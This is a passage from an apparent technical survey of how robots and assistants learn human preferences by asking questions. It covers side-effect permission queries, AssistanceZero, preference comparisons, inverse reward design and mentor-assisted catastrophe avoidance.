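A robot that could make up its own questions would need only ten questions. For each pair, it could describe an imaginary object with every feature except one and ask whether the person would keep it. If not, the missing feature is on the list. This is a reason to ask in advance even when a late answer would do no harm, because the robot may otherwise encounter a long series of uninformative situations. But the imaginary object may make no sense. If the pairs are opposites, such as empty and full, no object can have both. *Reliable prediction*, a wiki article on GreaterWrong,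 warns that learners that choose their own questions may ask "weird" ones that teach them little about realistic cases.

Dividing a problem into independent parts greatly reduces the number of questions a learner may need to ask. If the 20 features fall into four groups of five, each relevant to a different decision, a robot that memorizes every combination within each group needs at most 4 × 32 = 128 answers. Li and colleagues prove that the bounds for separate parts add up instead of multiplying. They also show that, with exact answers, a learner unsure which of several assumptions is correct can test them all at once by asking whenever one of them leaves the answer open or two of them disagree. The bound on its questions is the sum of the bounds for each assumption, plus one question for each assumption after the first.

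All these guarantees require the true rule to be among those the learner considers. Otherwise the limit on the number of questions still holds, but the learner's answers may be wrong. Li and colleagues leave this case as an open problem. For instance, a robot that assumes losses add up will learn that neither printouts nor handwriting matter, and will then throw away the printout with handwritten corrections without asking.

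### Asking only about what a useful plan would change

A robot with a particular job can ignore many features without knowing how the person's preferences relate to each other. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that knows how its actions affect its surroundings but not which changes the person would mind. It sorts features into those it may change, those it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. It won't follow any plan that could change a feature in the last group until the person gives permission.

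In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The person might object to changing any of these seven things, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations of permissions. The quickest route leaves dirt on the carpet. If that isn't allowed, the robot can open door 2 and either move box 1, move box 2 or walk all the way round the boxes. It has no reason to change anything else, whatever the person would permit.

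The robot can discover this without planning for all 128 combinations. It first makes a plan as if it could change anything. That plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on a list of relevant features. The robot then rules out the carpet and plans again, which adds box 1 and door 2 to the list. It keeps ruling out combinations of listed features until no new feature appears. Many combinations need no new plan, because if the best plan doesn't move any boxes, forbidding the robot to move boxes makes no difference. The example ends with four relevant features and 16 combinations, and the robot has to plan for only five of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method finds every plan that could be best under some set of permissions.

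Another hundred boxes in an unused room would therefore add no questions, though they might make each plan slower to compute. Extra relevant features are a bigger problem because in the worst case the robot has to plan for $2^r$ combinations of $r$ relevant features.

Suppose the robot may interrupt the person once and ask about at most $k$ features. Zhang and colleagues choose the set $Q$ that minimizes the robot's maximum regret, here the most value it could lose by asking about $Q$ instead of some other set of $k$ features. Write $V(\pi)$ for the value of plan $\pi$ and $F(\pi)$ for the uncertain features it changes. The maximum regret is

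$$\text{MR}(Q) = \max_{\pi:\,|F(\pi)| \le k} \Big[ V(\pi) - V^*\big(Q \cap F(\pi)\big) \Big],$$

where $V^*(A)$ is the value of the best plan that changes no uncertain features outside $A$, and $\pi$ ranges over the plans that could be best under some permissions. It is as if an opponent picked a plan, made the person allow exactly the changes in that plan, and then checked how much of it the robot had asked about.

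For example, suppose crossing the carpet costs 5, the routes past box 1 and box 2 cost 8 and 9, and walking round the boxes costs 12. A long detour that changes nothing costs 20. The robot can ask about two features:

| Features in the question | Maximum regret | When it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carpet and door 2 | 4 | The person would have allowed only box 1 and door 2 |
| Carpet and either box | 12 | The person would have allowed only box 1 and door 2 |
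| Any two without the carpet | 15 | The person would have allowed only the carpet |

The robot should ask about the carpet and door 2. It doesn't need to know how likely the person is to allow each change, which is an advantage when it has little experience to estimate from. But it may choose its question to guard against a very unlikely answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Crossing a carpet was free, and crossing bare floor usually carried a small penalty. The robot could ask one question about $k$ carpets before it set off. Over 1,500 layouts, their method matched the quality of an exhaustive search over the relevant carpets and became much faster than that search as $k$ increased. A greedy method that built up the question one plan at a time was nearly as good for small $k$ but worse for larger $k$. The difference was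 greatest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, which gives 210 possible questions. When the robot could ask about almost every carpet, a random choice also worked well.

The experiments involved only ten uncertain features, and the method assumes that permission to change one feature is no evidence about permission to change another. Some of the robot's questions are therefore redundant, since someone who lets it move one box will probably let it move a similar one. The robot has more to ask when permissions are more detailed, for example if the person might allow a door to be open for a while but not left open. A poorly chosen question is less likely to help, but it doesn't make this robot less safe, because the robot still won't change anything without permission.

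Rare side effects are a bigger difficulty because the robot rejects any plan that has any chance of changing a forbidden or uncertain feature. Even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a vase rules out a route. This didn't matter on the grid, where every action had a predictable result. In a real house, almost any route has some tiny chance of disturbing almost anything nearby, so the list of relevant features could grow to include most of the house. Designers could have the robot ignore chances below some threshold, but then it would never ask about an unlikely side effect that would be a disaster.

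The robot may also start with no permitted plan, such as when every route would change something it is unsure about. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents an algorithm for this case that aims to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.

### A building assistant that watches instead of asking

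The robot with the switch was unsure about seven features, whereas the software assistant in *AssistanceZero* has to work out the design of a whole house. It builds alongside a person in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks, and only the person can see the design. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 point for each one incorrectly placed or removed.

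No computer could store a probability for each of $10^{400}$ designs. The assistant instead estimates the probability of each kind of block at each position, which takes only 11,000 numbers. These are enough to score a move because the reward adds up block by block. If the probability of a brick at some position is $p$, placing one there has an expected immediate reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half. A neural network calculates the probabilities from everything both players have done so far, so a few blocks in a row can raise the probability of a whole wall.

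The assistant chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, also works this way, but it knows the rules for winning and can see the whole board. The building assistant knows neither the design nor what the person will do next, so its network has four outputs. One suggests moves, one estimates future reward, one predicts the person's next action and one predicts the design. At each simulated step, the search selects a move for the assistant, draws a move for the person from the prediction, and scores the result by averaging over designs:

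$$\hat{R}(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_\theta \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')\,R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta).$$

Here $h$ is the history before the two moves, $h'$ is the history after them, and $\theta$ is a design. During training, the assistant builds many houses with a simulated person. The researchers adjust the network after each batch so it better predicts the moves the search chose, the rewards that followed, the person's actions and the true design.

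PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns moves directly from reward, did much worse. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers compared the assistants on houses not in the training set, using two models of a person. One imitated recorded human players, and the other combined imitation with planning.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
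| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Network trained to copy a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Once training was over, the assistant did just as well without the search. The network's own suggestions were good enough.

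After a practice round, sixteen real people built the same house under four conditions. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the network that copied a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. These results are encouraging because the researchers had based their simulated people on only 18 recorded sessions with five players.

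The assistant never asks questions, because it can only move, place a block, remove a block or do nothing. It learns by watching the person and from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person removed one extra block, it removed the rest. In principle it could place a block it was unsure about to see whether the person removed it, which would work like a question, but the researchers don't report that it did this deliberately. They mention clarifying questions only as something that language models might learn from similar training.

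Watching the person build makes sense in this game. Identifying one of $10^{400}$ equally likely designs would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers, while the simulated person who combined imitation with planning used about 245 actions to build most of a house alone. The person would have to build anyway, so their actions provide information without extra work.

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved a bound for a short-sighted assistant whose help can never make things worse. Its regret, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the goals, a measure of how unpredictable they are. For equally likely goals, entropy is the logarithm of their number, so ten times as many goals add only about 3.3 bits. But $10^{400}$ equally likely designs still have an entropy of 1,329 bits, which is more than the number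 of actions needed to build the whole house. The bound would be useful only because real houses are far more predictable than random piles of blocks. It also doesn't strictly apply to this game, where help can make things worse because someone has to remove a wrongly placed block.

The results are consistent with this. The assistant built about a quarter of each house. Some of the work, such as digging foundations, requires little knowledge of the design, while finishing decorations require specific information. If one design in a thousand has a chimney in an odd place, the assistant will probably leave the chimney to the person. This is reasonable when the person can do the unusual part themselves. It would not help with a rare preference about something the assistant must never do, because the person might not anticipate the mistake.

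### Guarantees for assistance that repeats

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an assistant can learn to help well without searching through every possible policy. In each round, the person has one of $N$ preferences and takes one of $M_H$ actions. The assistant sees only the action, responds with one of $M_A$ actions, and then learns how much reward the two received. There are $M_H^N \times M_A^{M_H}$ possible pairs of person and assistant policies. With 20 preferences and ten actions each for the person and the assistant, there are $10^{30}$ pairs.

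We can think of the assistant's policy as a menu that lists its response to each action the person might take. The person picks the item that suits them best. Adding a useful item never makes the person worse off, but it helps less when the menu already has many good items. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and researchers already had efficient ways to maximize them approximately.

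The approximation affects the guarantee. Over $T$ rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define the $\alpha$-approximate assistance regret as

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the preference in round $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward the pair actually received. Their value of $\alpha$ is $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best pair of policies would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee is for an average that approaches 0.57. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists think is false.

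With these algorithms, total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the upper bound on average regret per round falls as $T^{-1/4}$. Reducing that bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of the person's actions stand for assistant policies, total regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many rounds.

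These results are a long way from a usable household assistant. The bound also contains the factor $M_H^{5/4}M_A^{3/4}$, which is 100 with ten actions on each side. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound stays above the largest possible regret until about 100 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. They also assume that the preferences are a fixed sequence unaffected by the assistant's actions, and that the person follows a learning algorithm too. The assistant can't ask a question, because each round ends after its response.

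The running time is polynomial in $N$, the number of possible preferences, which is helpful only when some other structure keeps $N$ small. If a preference can be any subset of 20 possible wishes, $N$ is over a million. For the houses in *AssistanceZero*, $N$ would be $10^{400}$, and an algorithm whose running time is proportional to that will never finish.

### Structure that limits growth and structure that hides it

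Structure limits the number of questions when the robot can work out the answers for the extra situations or doesn't need them. This can happen when preferences are additive, when decisions are independent, or when some features wouldn't be affected by any useful plan. Waiting to ask until a situation comes up mostly hides the growth, because with a detailed enough description every situation is new and the robot has to ask each time. Learning from typical examples can also hide the growth, because it leaves the unusual cases to the person.

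An assumption about structure can belong in either group, depending on whether it is true. A robot that assumes additive preferences asks the same 20 questions either way. It saves a million questions if the assumption is true, but otherwise it makes mistakes that it doesn't notice.

The robot can check its assumption by occasionally asking about a situation whose answer it thinks it already knows. If the assumption fails in a fraction $f$ of situations, $m$ random checks will all miss the problem with probability $(1-f)^m$, so a 95% chance of finding it takes about $3/f$ checks. Suppose every combination of 20 features is equally likely. An exception that arises whenever two particular features occur together affects a quarter of all situations, and 11 checks should reveal it. One that needs ten particular features affects 1 situation in 1,024 and takes about 3,100 checks. Finding an exception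 that applies to a single combination would require checking almost all of the million situations.

A fairly small number of random checks can justify an assumption about common situations, but not about rare ones. If someone cares a great deal about one unusual combination, the robot is more likely to learn of it by asking an open question about what must never happen than by sampling situations at random.

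## Robots that ask which of two motions a person prefers

The tidying robot could learn 20 weights from 20 answers, but only if each answer was an exact number. Few people could give a number for how much it matters that a robot arm keeps coffee away from their laptop, but most could watch two motions and say which they prefer. In active preference learning, the robot shows a person two motions, the person picks one, and the robot updates its belief about how much each feature of a motion matters. It then uses the new belief to choose the next pair. The robot normally asks all its questions before it starts work.

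### What the robot learns from one choice

Researchers usually describe a motion $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as its distance from the laptop, and assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum, $R_w(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. The robot can measure the features but doesn't know the weights $w$. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use a common model of how someone with weights $w$ chooses between motions $A$ and $B$:

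$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{e^{R_w(A)}}{e^{R_w(A)} + e^{R_w(B)}}.$$

The person picks each motion half the time if the two are equally good, and picks the better one more often as the difference in quality grows.

Suppose motion $A$ scores 3 for clearance from the laptop and 0 for speed, while $B$ scores 0 for clearance and 1 for speed. The robot thinks the person is equally likely to be careful, with a weight of 1 on both features, or indifferent to the laptop, with a weight of 0 on clearance and 1 on speed. A careful person values $A$ at 3 and $B$ at 1, so they pick $A$ with probability 0.88. An indifferent person values $A$ at 0 and $B$ at 1, so they pick $A$ with probability 0.27. If the person picks $A$, Bayes' rule gives

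$$P(\text{careful} \mid A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77.$$

If they pick $B$, the probability that they are careful falls to 0.14.

These numbers depend on how reliably people choose the better motion. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) multiply every reward by a coefficient $\beta$, which is higher for more reliable people. In the example $\beta$ is 1. If the robot assumed $\beta$ was 3, a single choice of $A$ would make it 95% sure that the person was careful, although an indifferent person makes that choice 27% of the time. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ harms learning much more than underestimating it, and that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people make many mistakes.

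### Choosing a pair that is easy to compare

Bıyık and colleagues choose the pair $Q$ with the highest information gain. If $q$ is the person's choice and $H$ is entropy, the information gain is

$$I(w;q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big].$$

$H(q \mid Q)$ measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will pick. The expectation measures how unsure the robot would still be if it knew the weights. This remaining uncertainty is high when the person finds the choice difficult. In the laptop example the two terms are 0.98 and 0.68 bits, so the answer gives an average of 0.30 bits of information about the weights. If the motions differed by twice as much in both features, the person would find the choice easier and the answer would give an average of 0.66 bits.

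With many features, the robot can't list every possible set of weights. It draws a sample $\Omega$ of $M$ sets from its belief and approximates the information gain by

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{w \in \Omega} P(q \mid Q, w)\, \log_2 \frac{M \, P(q \mid Q, w)}{\sum_{w' \in \Omega} P(q \mid Q, w')}.$$

An older method, volume removal, doesn't account for how hard the choice is. To learn how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate, a robot using this method might ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which divides the possible speeds in half but is a difference nobody can see. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same motion twice gets the best possible score under this method. The score for a pair is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the two answers, which gives 0.49 for the laptop question and 0.50 for two identical motions. The method had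 worked in practice only because computers tended not to find the question with the highest score.

Fifteen people compared the two methods in simulated driving and object-throwing tasks, and twelve did so with a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier to answer in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final motion that the robot learned from those questions.

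The robot subtracts a penalty $c(Q)$ from each question's information gain, asks the question with the highest result, and stops if that result is negative. Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping at this point is optimal if the goal is to maximize total information gain minus total penalties. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so the expected information gain from a series of questions is at most the sum of what each would yield if the robot asked it now. When every question's penalty exceeds its information gain, the total penalty for any series therefore exceeds its expected gain too.

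The same shortcut can fail if the robot asks questions to make better decisions. Suppose it is asked to fetch one of four jars, which differ in shelf and colour. Fetching the right jar is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and nothing 0. If the robot learns only the shelf or only the colour, it still has an even chance of being wrong, so fetching a jar is worth 0 on average, the same as fetching nothing. Either answer alone is therefore worth nothing, but both together are worth 1. A robot that stopped asking because no single answer was valuable would never fetch the jar.

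The rule also needs a penalty measured in bits, which is hard to relate to a minute of someone's time. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty so that questioning stopped roughly when further answers no longer improved the learned weights. That is a sensible way to avoid redundant questions, but the earlier ones still may not have been worth the person's trouble.

### When demonstrations leave gaps

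A robot may learn from demonstrations before it asks any questions. Someone guiding an arm as it carries coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pay little attention to its distance from a bystander. The cup will then pass the bystander at many different distances, and the robot may conclude that the distance doesn't matter. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that finds such gaps and uses preference questions to fill them.

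*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for finding features whose importance to a person is unclear from demonstrations. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, then compares that variation with two sets of simulated motions, one in which the feature affected the reward and one in which it didn't. Low variation suggests that the person controlled the feature carefully. High variation is ambiguous, because the person may not care about the feature or may not have been attending to it. Demonstrations alone can't distinguish these two explanations, because in the model a person's behaviour depends only on their attention to a feature multiplied by its weight, and the product is near zero in both cases.

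A language model therefore judges which features are relevant to the task. In the newer work, GPT-5.2 votes ten times on each feature, and a majority decides. The robot then resets its belief differently for each group:

| Group | Best guess for the weight | Uncertainty about the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well taught | Estimate from the demonstrations | As estimated from the demonstrations |
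| Poorly taught | 0 | As wide as possible |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Narrow, and narrower the more the votes agree |

Resetting the belief saves questions because the robot doesn't have to undo a false conclusion. If the demonstrations had left it only 5% sure that the person in the earlier example was careful about the laptop, it would need to see them choose $A$ three times in a row before it thought they were more likely careful than not. If it started at 50%, one such choice would raise its confidence to 77%. The reset also determines what the robot asks about, since it learns the most from a pair of motions that differ in a feature whose weight it is very unsure of.

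The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. Without this explanation, a question can be misleading. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has already learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question may pair a low motion that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't, and the person will think the robot still hasn't learned where to stack them.

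### Two simulated scenes and twelve people

Merker and colleagues tested their method with a simulated robot arm in two scenes, Stove and Coffee. In Stove, the arm carries a utensil, and the relevant features are the utensil's distance from a stove, a person and an overhead rack, and how directly the utensil points at the person. In Coffee, the arm carries a cup that should stay upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. Each scene also contains four irrelevant objects, such as a banana or a fork. The robot received ten simulated demonstrations that taught one or two of the four relevant features poorly, and each possible choice of those features was a separate case, for ten cases per scene. The researchers scored the robot by the true reward of the 20 motions it ranked highest in a separate test set.

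Across the 20 cases, the new method beat ordinary active preference learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in Stove, when the arm's distance from the person and the direction of the utensil were both poorly taught. The averages are a better guide to the method's likely benefit, because the 30.8% comes from the most favourable case and number of questions.

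The gain was smaller when the robot misclassified features. When it classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded a good estimate and needed several answers to recover it.

Explanations had mixed results in simulation. When only one feature was poorly taught, the robot's score rose over the first few questions and then fell. A simulated person who received an explanation considered only the feature it named, so their answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The robot kept increasing that feature's weight, and the other weights shrank because the method caps their overall size.

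Explanations helped when real people answered the questions. Twelve participants answered questions about the Coffee scene under four conditions, with or without the reset belief and with or without an explanation. In each condition, they answered ten questions with distance from the laptop poorly taught and ten with distance from the person poorly taught, for a total of 80 questions each. After ten questions, the reset and the explanation had each improved the learned reward significantly, by about the same amount, and the combination was better than either alone. One likely reason the results differed from the simulation is that simulated people weighed every feature consistently even without an explanation, which real people find difficult.

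Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer, better understood the purpose of the questions, and reported a lower workload. They didn't clearly prefer explanations, though. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features themselves.

The study provides good evidence that people can answer these questions, but it omits two difficult parts. The researchers told participants what the robot should care about, so the study didn't test whether the method can discover people's own preferences. They also gave the robot simulated demonstrations and the correct grouping of features, so the robot couldn't group them incorrectly.

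### How many pairs the robot could show

For each scene, Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 motions, with ten variations for each of 5,000 combinations of start and end positions. Any two of these would give about 1.25 billion pairs. But the robot takes its questions only from the 60% of motions reserved for training, so the number of possible questions is

$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 29{,}999}{2} = 449{,}985{,}000.$$

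The two motions in a pair can have different start and end positions. If they had to match, the full set of 50,000 motions would contain only 225,000 pairs.

Doubling the number of motions would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, which would mostly add computation because the robot would still have only eight weights to learn. With a sample of 100 possible weights, scoring every pair would require calculating about 45 billion probabilities before each question. Bıyık and colleagues instead generated 500,000 pairs and chose among those.

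A large set of motions helps the robot ask about unusual ones. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 motions pass directly over the laptop. About 900,000 pairs contain exactly one of these motions, or 0.2% of all pairs. Ten random questions would have a 2% chance of including such a pair, but a robot that searches for informative questions can find one whenever it is unsure how passing over the laptop affects the person's preference.

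The available motions can still limit what a robot learns. Merker and colleagues also tried their method on a real arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the arm had not learned well from demonstrations to keep away from the cat, it still carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions with ordinary preference learning than with the new method. Few of the available motions stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so the robot had few pairs from which to learn to balance the two.

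### Questions that change no decision

Information gain treats uncertainty about every weight alike, as do the methods that would have the food-collecting robot ask about the cherry and the pear. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this applies even to weights that matter for only a small subset of motions.

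Ellis and colleagues instead have the designer choose a function $f(w,w')$ that measures how similarly two sets of weights would make the robot behave. It might compare how they rank a set of motions, or which answers they predict to a set of questions. The robot then picks the question after which two sets of weights drawn from its updated belief should be most alike. It can calculate this from its current belief by maximizing

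$$\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid Q,w)\,P(q \mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(q \mid Q,w'')\big]}.$$

Once all the remaining candidates lead to the same behaviour, no further question can raise the score, even if the robot still doesn't know the exact weights.

Suppose a robot is completely unsure about two yes-or-no preferences, and one determines 99% of its choices while the other determines 1%. If the person always answers correctly, a question about either one gives exactly 1 bit of information. Before any questions, two candidate sets of preferences agree on an average of 50% of choices. An answer about the common preference raises that average to 99.5%, while an answer about the rare one raises it only to 50.5%. The robot should therefore ask about the common preference first.

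In three experiments with simulated people, Ellis and colleagues found that scoring questions by behaviour beat information gain by up to 85%. The system learned in one setting and then had to act in another. In one test, a robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking about one model of robot arm, then had to apply the answer to a different model. In another, a system learned a simulated user's taste in writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. Information gain did worse because it did not account for where the system would use what it learned.

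This has both advantages and disadvantages in rare situations. If a mistake about the rare preference were 1,000 times as harmful, the value-of-information rule would make an answer about it worth about ten times as much as an answer about the common one. A robot that counted only how often candidates agree would still ask about the common preference. Some of the measures that Ellis and colleagues use account for the size of reward differences, but all of them depend on a set of motions or questions that represents the robot's future work. If that set contains no emergencies, the robot has no reason to ask about them. Designers could add emergencies and give them extra weight, but they would need to know in advance which ones matter.

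### Preferences that good behaviour never reveals

A robot can also miss a preference because the best choice in training happens to satisfy it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with Alice, who is writing a reward function for an assistant that buys flights. She likes low prices, but she would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid a red-eye (overnight) flight. At first she penalizes only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. Because the assistant has never wrongly chosen a red-eye flight, she forgets to penalize them, and it buys one the next time it shops.

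An earlier method, inverse reward design, would treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wanted in training, instead of as a complete statement of her preferences. But this evidence shows only that the $7 flight was best. To learn about red-eye flights, the assistant has to ask about options that Alice would never choose while the $7 flight was available. It offers her two reward functions, one that would lead to an $8 daytime flight and one that would lead to a $6 red-eye flight. Alice picks the first, so the assistant can infer that she will pay more to avoid flying overnight.

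The assistant chooses these questions by information gain and can put more than two reward functions in each. There are about 75 million ways to choose five reward functions from a pool of 100, so Mindermann and colleagues add them to the question one at a time, which takes a few hundred evaluations. This method worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions. The assistant can also ask the person to set the weights of a few features while it holds the rest fixed, for example by moving sliders and watching how the behaviour changes.

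In simulated flight shopping and navigation, as few as five questions led to better decisions in new environments than the earlier method did, even when the questions had few options and were chosen at random. Questions with many options worked better at the start because they quickly identified the best behaviour. Questions with few options became more useful later, when the remaining uncertainty was about options the person would normally reject. All the answers came from simulated people, and real people might find it hard to choose between two bad flights.

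### What the robot can ask about situations nobody demonstrated

Alice's assistant could ask about red-eye flights only because its training environment contained some. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from training. The choice model implies the same limit for preference questions, since the probability of choosing $A$ depends only on $w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B))$. If no motion the robot can show involves a cat, the difference in distance from the cat is always zero, so the robot can't learn the person's preferences about cats however many questions it asks.

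Designers can get round this by adding a cat to the simulation, which is an advantage over demonstrations. Participants in the Coffee study watched simulated motions because performing arbitrary ones on a real arm would have been unsafe. A person can likewise compare two ways of carrying a knife past a simulated cat without putting a real one at risk, and long before a cat enters the kitchen. But this works only if someone thinks to include the cat. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that future systems could actively choose their training environments, which might help with unusual arrangements of familiar things but not with a feature that nobody has defined.

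A robot may not ask about a feature even if the feature is on its list. Merker and colleagues point out that some features stay constant or rarely come up during training. If an obstacle stands at the far edge of the table in every demonstration, the arm's distance from it may hardly vary. The robot could then wrongly conclude that the person controlled that distance carefully, and remain confident of this with almost no evidence.

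The relevance filter may be a bigger problem. Merker and colleagues instruct GPT-5.2 to count a feature as relevant only if ignoring it "would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and as irrelevant if the case is unclear. This reasonably excludes a banana on the table, but it also excludes anything that matters only in rare situations, however serious they are. The robot then starts out fairly sure that the excluded feature's weight is zero. If it also asks people to focus on other features, it assumes that their answers don't depend on the excluded one, so no answer can correct the mistake.

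Designers could instead ask the language model whether ignoring a feature might ever cause serious harm. This would include many more features, so the robot would need to choose among them by value of information rather than information gain.

Answers about ordinary motions apply to a rare situation only if the robot's assumptions about the reward function still hold there. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose preferences depended on combinations of features. The system learned these preferences well when it allowed for combinations, even though each question concerned simple weighted sums. But when it wrongly assumed that the features add up, it made poor decisions in new environments despite having little remaining uncertainty about the reward function. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule would make this problem worse, because it stops the robot from asking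 more questions once its uncertainty is low enough that another answer is expected to add little information.

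## An agent that asks a mentor to avoid irreparable mistakes

A robot that draws the wrong conclusion from preference questions can often correct it later. A fatal surgical error or a car crash can't be undone, so an agent can't learn about such mistakes by making them. It can't ask about them all in advance either, because nobody can list every dangerous situation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can ask a mentor for help as it learns on the job. In each round, the agent sees an input describing its situation, then either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor what they would do and does that. The agent should end up almost as safe as the mentor while asking in an ever smaller share of rounds.

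Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. Suppose a program reads X-rays and, for each patient with a spot on the lung, either orders a biopsy or sends the patient home. Its mentor is a doctor, and a catastrophe occurs when a patient dies because of the wrong choice.

### Why the chances multiply

Let $x_t$ be the input in round $t$ and $y_t$ the action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product of its payoffs. With a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, that chance is

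$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

For a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, the risk in each round has to be about 1 in 100,000. For a million rounds, it has to be about 1 in 100 million.

Most theory about agents that learn while they work adds up the payoffs, which would hide a catastrophe. An agent that scores 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has the same total, 999, as one that scores 1 in 999 rounds and 0 in the other, but the second agent is certain to cause a catastrophe.

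Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as a difference between two products. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the action the mentor would take for input $x$, the agent's regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

When payoffs add up over rounds, researchers are usually satisfied if the average regret per round approaches zero. An agent could then lose 1,000 points over a million rounds and still count as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total expected regret to approach zero as $T$, the planned length of the job, grows. This is possible even though risk accumulates as the agent works, because the agent knows $T$ from the start. If the job is longer, the agent can be stricter from the first round about when it acts alone, which can make its total risk smaller.

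The agent never observes its payoffs. If the program sends someone home and nothing goes wrong, it can't tell whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. It learns only by seeing what the doctor does.

### Borrowing an answer from a similar case

The program will never see exactly the same X-ray twice, so it has to apply what the doctor did for one patient to another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that there is some number $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

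$$\big|\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x)\big) - \mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x')\big)\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The left side is the difference in payoff, on the current input $x$, between doing what the mentor would do and copying what the mentor did for $x'$. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two inputs.

Suppose $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre and the doctor sent home a patient with a 3.0 mm spot. Sending home a patient with a 3.1 mm spot would then lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. For a 9 mm spot the limit is 0.06, so the program should ask. Even a loss of 0.001 is too much if it happens a thousand times, so the program's mistakes need to be few as well as small.

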